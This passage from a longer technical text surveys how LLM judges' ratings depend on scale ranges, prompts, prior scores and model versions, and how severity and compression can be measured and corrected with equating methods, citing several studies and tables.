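Numbers also have meanings of their own, as the rating tasks in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study illustrate. They generated sentences with Grok 4.1 and recruited people to rate them from 1 to 7. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and fifteen rated each of 521 others for toxicity. The ten judges rated the same sentences on four ranges: whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and decimals from 0 to 1.

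Each range came with three prompts. The shortest contained little more than the task and the range, the middle one added instructions and three scored examples, and the longest explained the scale in detail and included more examples. Ten judges, four ranges and three prompts make 120 designs for each task.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the ratings to the 1-to-7 scale and subtracted the human average from the judge's average to get each design's bias. Ignoring its sign, the bias averaged 0.11 points. Ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out when bias is calculated this way, and the typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The judges still came closer to the human toxicity ratings than two widely used classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, which rated sentences too low by 1.03 and 0.82 points on average.

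One of the four ranges stood out in the toxicity task.

| Range | Average size of bias | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

With the same judge and the same level of prompt detail, changing the range shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Excluding the −3 to 3 range, the largest shift was 0.29. Yet −3 to 3 is 1 to 7 with 4 subtracted from every number, so a judge that treated the numbers only as ordered labels would give equivalent ratings on both.

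Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint of the toxicity scale. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0, the conversion turns it into a 4, which the human raters' form defined as "moderately toxic". The sentiment results support this explanation, because the midpoint of the sentiment scale is neutral and the average bias was 0.08 for both ranges.

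More detailed prompts reduced the average toxicity bias from 0.21 to 0.12, but most of the reduction came from this one range. On the other three, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. The experiment can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the examples. The examples came from sentences that people had already rated, so they may also have taught the judges how those people used the scale.

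Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the main source of variation because it largely determines whether ratings tend to be high or low. However, the scale's range had a slightly larger average effect on the size of the toxicity bias, at 0.19 points compared with 0.15 for the model. Excluding the −3 to 3 range lowers the effect of range to 0.07. Which model judged best also depended on the range and prompt. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten models in four of the twelve range and prompt combinations, and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three judges that used different models, and could also differ in range and prompt, reduced the bias by 35 percent for toxicity and 37 percent for sentiment.

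Unusual endpoints can distort ratings more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini rate its own answers on many ranges and converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its average was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5 and 88.3 with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. Across six benchmarks, a range of 6 to 7 moved 16 percent of ratings by more than 10 points from their 0-to-5 values, while a range of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 82 percent. A judge that gives 7 as its top mark would produce such a shift, because 7 on the 6.2-to-7.2 range converts to only 80 out of 100.

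Studies disagree about which ordinary range is best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had slightly better results with 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with 1 to 7, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the closest agreement with people on 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. Differences in study design could explain much of this disagreement. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match an average human rating of, for example, 4.6 for a sentence. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every range, so their 0-to-5 scale wasn't coarse. Their human raters also rescored everything on each range, so the weaker agreement on 0 to 10 may come from the people as much as from the judges.

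Kim and colleagues compared each range with the same judge's 0-to-5 ratings. This comparison shows how much the ranges differ but not which is most accurate. In their experiment, a range of −5 to 5 did little harm, with an average of 97.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard answers scored so close to the top that GPT-5-mini would rarely have used the numbers around 0, where the toxicity judges probably went wrong.

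### Earlier scores and other opinions

In psychology, *anchoring bias* is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. People who saw 10 estimated that African countries made up 25 percent of the United Nations, while people who saw 65 estimated 45 percent.

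A judge's prompt can contain such a number when software revises a response until it passes and includes the previous score each time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a previous score on eight judges: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and three Llama 3 models. The judges rated 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with a cut score of 4. Some prompts had no history, some described the text as a revision, and some also gave an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from below 4.

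The experiment included 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable rating. Most of these evaluations were repetitions, so the evidence still rests on 20 texts.

Seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower ratings on average when the prompt included the full history. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The share of ratings that reached the cut score fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

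The value of the previous score may not be the main cause of the lower ratings, because any score below 4 also implies that the text has already failed once. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt gave the attempt number and previous score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the previous score, which looks more like the wheel of fortune effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test previous scores of 4 or higher, so it is unknown whether a high previous score raises ratings.

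Labels in the prompt can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 messages from a compliance system that sorts them into three classes. Among 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3 percent when the prompt included it. In another set, GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without a label, but changed 17 of those answers to match a wrong label that the researchers added to the prompt.

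Warning the judge to ignore the history worked only some of the time. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy in that other set of messages, but the history still lowered GPT-4.1's ratings of the summary by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the judge to analyse each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

Useful anchors also change ratings, so a change alone doesn't establish bias. Checking which responses' ratings change helps. When Guerra and colleagues showed judges the correct answer, ratings of correct answers rose by about 1 point and ratings of incorrect ones fell by 0.7. In graded response model terms, the judges' discrimination improved. The random previous scores contained no information about the texts and mostly pushed ratings down, much as greater severity would.

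Other people's opinions are harder to classify, because they may or may not be informative. Guerra and colleagues also had judges rate the same answers with and without the views of six simulated people. For one benchmark, TruthfulQA, they added GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini as judges. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings changed little in either case. An average over such judges could look stable because their opposite reactions cancel out. Guerra and colleagues suggest having each judge rate the answer before it sees the discussion, then reporting whether the discussion changes the rating.

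## Strict and lenient judges, and how to put them on one scale

Two judges can receive the same prompt, with the same level descriptions and reference answer, and still differ in severity. The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human ratings, doesn't detect this. The Pearson correlation uses only how far each rating lies from that rater's own average:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

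If a judge lowers every rating by 2 points, its average also falls by 2 and $r$ stays the same. Halving every rating also leaves $r$ unchanged, because the factor cancels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which a judge's ratings of five AI-written case summaries correlate perfectly with a worker's, yet the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

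### Twelve judges grade the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity in a preregistered audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the ratings. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on the exam's rubric, which has five competencies worth 0 to 200 points each, in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1,000. The human scores came from evaluators on public essay-correction websites.

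| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
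| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same correlation, but their average scores are 219 points apart. That is more than one 40-point step on each of the five competencies. This gap doesn't depend on the table's zero point, which is uncertain because each essay has only one human score and nobody knows how strict the human evaluators were.

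Eleven of the judges (the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study) also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people rated each essay. All 11 were stricter than the human raters on all four sets of essays. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while the two human raters differed by 1 percent at most. The strictest and most lenient of 11 judges will naturally differ more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters', although two people are too few for a reliable estimate of how much trained raters vary.

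A judge's severity on one task poorly predicted its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English essays lower than the human raters did, by 19 percent of the score range. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' order from lenient to strict stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones also shifted severity, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A correction for severity therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of task for which it was estimated.

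Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the Portuguese ratings by source.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge (overall severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% |
| Repetition of the same rating | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% |

Correcting each judge's severity can remove the 16.7 percent. No single adjustment per judge can remove the judge-by-essay share, which is disagreement about particular essays, such as when one judge rates an essay higher than its usual severity would predict. Averaging repeated ratings shrinks only the 7.8 percent, so a developer who averages many ratings from a strict judge gets a stable rating that is still too low. Much of the 7.8 percent came from the sampling temperature of 0.7, and lowering the temperature to 0 changed no judge's severity by more than 9 points.

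Sunkavalli used the five competency scores to look for halo, in which a general impression of an essay influences ratings that should be separate. When judges and people rated the same traits of the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. The preregistered comparison had suggested that judges showed more halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones. Asking for each competency score in a separate call roughly halved the halo in the six cheapest judges.

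### Real compression and regression to the mean

Severity can also vary with quality. For the fifth of the Portuguese essays with the lowest human scores, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score, and for the highest fifth they averaged 216 points below it. Regression to the mean would produce some of this apparent compression even with a perfectly calibrated judge. The lowest fifth includes essays that a person happened to underrate, and a judge that doesn't share the mistake will rate them higher. The reverse happens in the highest fifth.

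The English essays allow a fairer check because they have two human raters. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rater's score and then compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. If the first rater underrated an essay by chance, that error affects neither the judge's score nor the second rater's, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

On two of the four sets of essays, all 11 judges became stricter relative to the second human rater as quality rose. Comparing the two human raters in the same way gave a slope in the opposite direction, so the method itself probably did not produce this result. One set showed no such compression, and the pattern reversed on a set of long narratives. The compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures overstate it. Where it occurs, adding the same number of points to every rating would overcorrect weak essays and undercorrect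 strong ones.

### Does severity change which judge looks best?

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change the ranking of judges by quadratically weighted kappa. This agreement statistic penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and, unlike correlation, is partly sensitive to severity. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from that judge's ratings of the other half, and ranked the judges before and after the correction.

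Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce among so many pairs. This null result rules out only large effects, because the judges' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.38 on the full set of essays and a reversal would have had to span about half of that range to count. The test was also only about ranking judges, so it does not show whether severity affects a pass rate.

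### Correct order and correct level

Lyu and Thompson studied pass rates directly. They used 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, made by American workers with experience in the relevant occupation. A rating of 7 or higher on a nine-point scale meant the response was acceptable without edits. They compared the workers with 33 judge configurations, which combined models from six families with different prompts and settings.

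Most configurations could order the responses to some extent. When a worker had rated two responses to the same task differently, 25 of the 33 configurations matched the worker's order at least 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half right. The best reached 65.8 percent, but a simple statistical model that Lyu and Thompson trained on the words in each response reached 64.3 percent.

The workers accepted 61.1 percent of the responses. The judges accepted between 3.0 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) and 97.9 percent (Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly everything an 8). Opus and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B ordered the responses about equally well, at 59.5 and 59.6 percent, but Qwen's average rating was 4.4 points higher, and it accepted 89.8 percent.

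A correct average rating doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it passed 78.4 percent of the responses because its ratings clustered near the cut score.

Lyu and Thompson then repeatedly chose the best configuration on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose by accuracy of order, the acceptance rate was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing by acceptance rate cut this error to 5.8 points and lowered the accuracy of order by only 1.8 points. Choosing by the smallest error in the average rating was worst, with an acceptance rate error of 17.3 points.

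Some prompt changes help a judge put responses in the right order but make the overall level of its ratings less accurate. When the fine-tuned Qwen judge rated all the responses to a task together, with worked examples, its accuracy at ordering them rose from 59.6 to 65.8 percent, but its correlation with the workers' average rating for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. This is probably because the judge began rating responses relative to each other, so the best of five poor responses could still earn a high rating. Lyu and Thompson replicated this pattern on separate tasks and workers, but found it clearly only in this fine-tuned model.

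Each response had only one worker's rating, so a disagreement about a single response could be the worker's mistake. But random mistakes would mostly cancel in an average over 4,501 ratings, so they can't explain why Opus averaged 3.2 points below the workers.

### What happens when a new version replaces a judge

Severity can also change when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli's 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and the Portuguese scores shifted in every pair.

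| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, whereas Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement stays the same. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes to its software might have contributed to the shifts.

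Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided that problem by using fixed copies of open-weight models to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. The models rated machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 27B was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 27B by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 31B seemed a little stricter than Gemma 3 27B, but the difference on the main set of proposals could be chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same rating. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. Among the neighbouring Qwen3 sizes and MiniMax releases they compared, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a robust gain.

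Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all ratings have shifted together, a developer can rescale them. If the order has changed, rescaling can't restore it, and the developer must rate the old items again with the new judge. If the new judge no longer distinguishes between items, the developer shouldn't use it. Real updates can combine these changes. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mostly a shift, yet 37 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. Some of that turnover would probably occur between two runs of the same judge.

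A developer can detect a shift by keeping a fixed set of items and rating them again with each new version of the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

A fixed set also helps determine whether a drop in a chatbot's average rating comes from a worse chatbot or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge keep rating old items with fixed human labels, because changes in the chatbot can't affect those ratings. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this method detected the change in all 60 test runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

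Li's statistical test allows continuous checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new rating, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. Sunkavalli's 20-essay check has a false alarm rate of about 5 percent each time, so a team that runs it weekly can expect some false alarms too.

### Three ways to link two scales

Test developers have long faced a similar problem when two versions of an exam differ in difficulty. They convert scores from one version to the scale of the other, which is called equating. For an AI judge, the usual procedure is to collect human scores for a small set of anchor items, have the judge rate the same items, and use the two sets of scores to convert the judge's later ratings to the human scale.

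Suppose people and a judge have scored five anchor essays on the 1,000-point scale.

| Judge | Human | After mean offset | After linear equating | After equipercentile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 400 | 520 | 440 | 400 |
| 400 | 560 | 560 | 520 | 560 |
| 440 | 640 | 600 | 600 | 640 |
| 480 | 680 | 640 | 680 | 680 |
| 520 | 720 | 680 | 760 | 720 |

The judge's average is 440 and the human average is 600. A *mean offset* adds the difference of 160 to every rating. This corrects severity, but the converted scores still run only from 520 to 680.

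*Linear equating*, in its classic form, also matches the standard deviation. If $j$ is the judge's rating, $\bar{j}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the judge and human averages, and $s_j$ and $s_h$ are their standard deviations, the converted score is

$$\bar{h} + \frac{s_h}{s_j}(j - \bar{j}).$$

The human standard deviation here is twice the judge's. A rating of 520 is 80 above the judge's average, so it becomes 600 + 2 × 80 = 760.

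*Equipercentile matching* replaces each rating with the human score at the same percentile. For example, the judge's second-lowest rating becomes the second-lowest human score. The spacing can change along the scale, so this method can correct uneven compression. With only five anchors, it reproduces the human scores exactly, including any errors in them.

None of these methods takes into account which human score belongs to which essay, so shuffling the human scores among the essays would leave every conversion unchanged. A judge whose ratings had nothing to do with quality could therefore still match the human distribution after conversion.

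Least-squares regression does use the pairs. It multiplies the slope in the formula above by the correlation $r$, which pulls predictions towards the human average when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) suggests treating a slope below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge needs attention. Regression gives the best straight-line predictions for individual items, but the converted scores vary less than human scores.

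### What linking repaired in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tested the conversions by fitting them to 100 anchor essays and applying them to 400 others, repeating this over 200 random splits. The errors below are root-mean-square errors averaged over the 12 judges. The last two columns show how often Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges, disagreed with the human score at a cut score of 600.

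| Conversion | Error in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A mean offset greatly improved Nova Lite's pass-or-fail decisions, but they still differed from those based on human scores for 26 percent of essays. Some of these disagreements are due to errors in the human scores.

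Linking worked much better for averages. Without it, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would make a group of students' average appear to fall by 133 points. Linking each version to the same human scale with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and a single attempt would usually be off by no more than 13 points.

Most of the extra error in equipercentile matching likely comes from keeping the full human spread when the judge is only moderately accurate, although Sunkavalli attributes it to overfitting. The audit's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and a typical judge's correlation with them was 0.52. Matching the judge's spread to the human spread should then give an error of about $180\sqrt{2(1 - 0.52)} \approx 176$ points, even with unlimited anchors, while regression should give about $180\sqrt{1 - 0.52^2}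 \approx 154$. The audit's errors were close to these values, at 178 for equipercentile matching and 154 for linear equating, which suggests that its linear equating was a form of regression.

Keeping the spread did make the overall pass rate correct, though, because equipercentile matching wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed. The other two conversions' pass rates were about 6 percentage points too high.

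Lyu and Thompson found the same trade-off. After they converted the judges' ratings into predictions of the workers' ratings, the average rating was almost exactly right, but applying the cut score of 7 still gave an acceptance rate that was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Predicting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. Assigning every response the workers' overall acceptance rate, without any judge, did just as well, so the small error isn't evidence of a good judge. The converted ratings explained at most 8.5 percent of the variance in individual workers' ratings.

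### Quantile matching on five-point scales

Equipercentile matching did better in *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which tests a version called streaming quantile matching. This version updates the percentiles after each new human score instead of waiting for a full set of anchors. The paper compares it with 16 other conversion methods on five collections of human ratings, using GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B as the main judges.

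Streaming quantile matching reduced the typical difference from the human rating by 31 percent, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Linear regression was nearly as good, at 0.55. The methods differed more in how well they reproduced the distribution of human ratings. Subasic and colleagues measured this as the average distance the ratings would have to move to match that distribution. Quantile matching reduced the distance by 28 percent, and regression by only 1 percent. Quantile matching may have worked well here partly because a five-point scale has few percentiles to estimate.

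The comparison may favour streaming methods somewhat, because it appears to use the best result each one reached as human scores accumulated, whereas some of the other methods had only one result. Conversion also left the typical rank correlation with human scores unchanged at 0.49. None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own criteria. A judge may be strict on one task and lenient on another, and a single conversion can't correct both.

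### How many anchors are enough

Estimating an average takes few anchors. In the essay audit, a mean offset had an error of 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors are needed to estimate a slope, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that rescaling with fewer than about 40 gave no reliable improvement.

Fitting a flexible curve takes even more anchors. Morandi simulated a judge with a curved bias, using GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. With 100 anchors, a straight line and a small neural network had similar errors for individual items. With 1,500, the neural network's error was 0.32 points, compared with 0.36 for the straight line. Because Morandi built in the curve, the experiment doesn't show how often real judges' scores need a curved correction.

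In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the mean and standard deviation of judges' ratings, using 32 carefully chosen anchors. They fitted conversions for four judges on recorded conversations between people, then applied the conversions to 200 phone calls about flight bookings, most with AI agents. The average distance between the judges' distributions of overall ratings fell from 1.44 to 0.29 points.

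The judges' ratings were now on similar scales but still contained little information about which calls had gone well. When Züfle and colleagues compared pairs of calls, no judge was better at identifying the more successful agent than a rule that always picked the shorter call. The rule matched the human majority 65 percent of the time, while individual human raters agreed with the other raters 84 percent of the time. Rescaling can't improve the judges' accuracy in these comparisons, because it leaves the order of the calls unchanged.

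## Ratings that crowd into a few categories

*Compression* occurs when a judge uses a narrower part of the scale than the responses warrant. If a judge gives a 4 to 80 of 100 responses, no conversion to another scale can separate those 80, because every 4 becomes the same new value.

A judge shows *central tendency* when its ratings crowd toward the middle of the scale. Some judges' ratings crowd at the top instead. The table shows both patterns for 100 imaginary responses, with 20 at each of five levels according to a trusted reference.

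| Rating | Reference | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 50 |

The counts show where each judge's ratings fell. The ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the reference's shows how much the spread shrank. This is 0.63 for P and 0.60 for Q, so the ratio alone can't distinguish central tendency from crowding at the top. Both measures need the reference column, because if half of the responses deserved a 5, Q's 50 top ratings would not indicate a problem.

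Without reference scores, an analyst can still check the share of ratings in the most common category. Zhang and Yang treat a share above one half as a warning that a judge has stopped distinguishing between items. Their other check, the distance between groups of items divided by the spread within each group, becomes unstable when a judge gives nearly everything the same rating. Alone, it needed at least 40 items to diagnose their collapsed Mistral judge. Adding the common-category check gave 84 percent agreement with 12 items and 100 percent with 32.

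A third measure is the slope of the line that predicts the judge's rating from the reference score. A slope of 1 means that the judge's ratings rise by one point, on average, for each point in the reference score. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the reference's. A low slope can therefore come from a narrow range of judge ratings, which is compression, or from a weak correlation alone.

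### How regression to the mean imitates compression

A regression slope below 1 can make a judge seem to avoid extremes even when it uses the scale as widely as a person does. If their ratings are equally spread and correlate at 0.5, the slope for predicting the judge's rating from the person's is 0.5, so responses that the person rated 2 points above average get judge ratings only 1 point above average. The slope for predicting the person's rating from the judge's is also 0.5, which would wrongly imply that the person avoids extremes. Sunkavalli checked for this effect, called regression to the mean, with a second human rating.

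With only one human rating, the ratio of standard deviations is a better guide to compression than the slope, although random noise can hide compression by widening the spread of a judge's ratings. In Lyu and Thompson's workplace study, the ratio was 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose pass rate was far too high even though its average rating was nearly correct.

An accuracy figure that leaves out ties can also hide the problem by making a nearly constant judge look useful. In that study, Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly everything an 8. Among the pairs of responses that workers had ordered, it gave the two responses different ratings in only 5.1 percent and tied the rest. It agreed with the workers on 63 percent of the pairs it did order, but when ties are counted as half right, its accuracy was 51 percent, barely better than guessing.

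### How a fixed top and bottom can imitate bias

Ratings also bunch up because a scale ends. This can mislead an auditor who is looking for favouritism.

Suppose the auditor suspects that judge X favours one of two chatbots. A natural test is to calculate the gap between the chatbots' average ratings from X, then subtract the gap between their average ratings from another judge, Y. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences*. If X is simply more lenient than Y, the leniency should raise both chatbots' ratings equally and cancel out.

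On a five-point scale, judges who differ only in severity can give different gaps between the same two chatbots. Suppose the two judges from the many-facet Rasch example rate chatbots whose responses have qualities of 1 and −3. X's average ratings are 4.2 and 1.3, a gap of 2.9 points. Y's are 3.0 and 1.1, a gap of 1.9. The difference of about 1 point looks like favouritism from X, but it arises because Y's average for the weak chatbot is already close to the scale's minimum of 1.

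The underlying problem is that the difference between two ordinal outcomes isn't well defined (Yamauchi, 2020, *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*). The auditor can avoid it by fitting an ordinal model and testing whether X needs an extra adjustment for one chatbot. In this example the true adjustment is zero. But the test needs some ratings away from the bottom of the scale, because a chatbot's ratings provide little information about how the judges differ if they are all 1s.

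*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) raises a similar concern about ratings of gains and losses from −50 to +50. The ratings rise more slowly as the outcomes grow, which could reflect either weaker sensitivity to large outcomes or too few numbers on the scale. The paper proposes checking this with a wider scale and with a scale whose endpoints refer to specific outcomes, but it runs neither check. It also points out that a symmetric scale wouldn't explain why the curves for gains and losses differ.

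### Clock drawings on a 0-to-5 scale

Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. On the Shulman scale, an unrecognisable clock scores 0 and an accurate one scores 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet 597 such drawings and a description of all six levels. They chose 100 drawings at each human-scored level except level 0, which had only 97.

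All the judges gave too few 0s and 5s. GPT-5, the most accurate, scored 57 of the 97 worst drawings as 1 and 60 of the 100 best as 4. Agreement within one point does not show this problem because it counts these scores as matches. By that measure, GPT-5 agreed with the human score on 92 percent of drawings, about the same as an image model the researchers had trained on human scores (91 percent).

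Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations by changing the prompt. The first was that the judge lacked a reference for what a 0 or a 5 looks like, so one version added five scored drawings for each level. The second was that medical language made the judge's ratings cautious, so another version removed that language and presented the task as rating image quality.

| GPT-5's prompt | Average error | 0s scored as 0 | 5s scored as 5 |
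|---|---|---|---|
| Level descriptions | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Level descriptions and 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Level descriptions without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples improved ratings considerably at the top of the scale but only slightly at the bottom. Removing the medical terms made the ratings worse. Ratings of 386 drawings from patients in Thailand were also pulled toward the middle of the scale.

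Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable, because no rater can score a 5 too high or a 0 too low. The trained image model is a fairer comparison because it faces the same limits. Errors toward the middle made up 34.0 percent of GPT-5's ratings and 25.6 percent of the image model's. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). So GPT-5 seems to compress its ratings more, but the difference in slope is small. The image model had also been trained on thousands of examples, from which it learned where the human scorers drew their boundaries.

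Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but tends not to give them extreme scores. That explanation fits the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s, but not the top, where it gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and to 26 of the true 4s. If GPT-5 had only set a high boundary for a 5, it would still have given more 5s to the better drawings. It apparently didn't distinguish 4s from 5s as the human scorers did, and lowering its boundary would not fix that.

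Binarizing these scores would hide much of GPT-5's compression. The study counts a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't affect the classification. Strictness around the boundary between 3 and 4 matters far more at this cutoff than avoidance of the endpoints. GPT-5 correctly classified as unimpaired 81 percent of the drawings with human scores of 4 or 5, close to the image model's 85 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 28 percent, because it often gave good drawings a 3 or less.

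### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

Managers rarely give employees the lowest ratings, and they give most employees the middle rating or the one above it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini does the same in three settings with increasingly objective evidence.

In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives on a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). The prompt gave only the executive's name and the company's name. About 60 percent of the executives received the middle rating, "meets expectations", and almost nobody received a 1. Rilke and Sliwka then redefined the ratings as fifths of the S&P 500, so that a 1 meant the worst 20 percent. GPT-5-mini still gave a 1 to only 0.2 percent of the executives and a 2 to 3.4 percent. Rating five executives in one prompt raised the share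 of 1s to only 0.8 percent.

The shortage of 1s alone doesn't prove a bias, because a judge that knows little about an executive has good reason to choose the middle. But that uncertainty should keep ratings away from both ends, so the average should be near 3. GPT-5-mini averaged about 3.6 on the redefined scale, which is lenient.

In the second setting, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five assigned levels of quality, which served as a known standard. A separate copy rated them without seeing the level. With the ordinary labels, the rater mostly gave applications at the lowest level a 2 or 3. When it rated five applications together and the labels referred to fifths, it gave each rating to about 20 percent of the applications.

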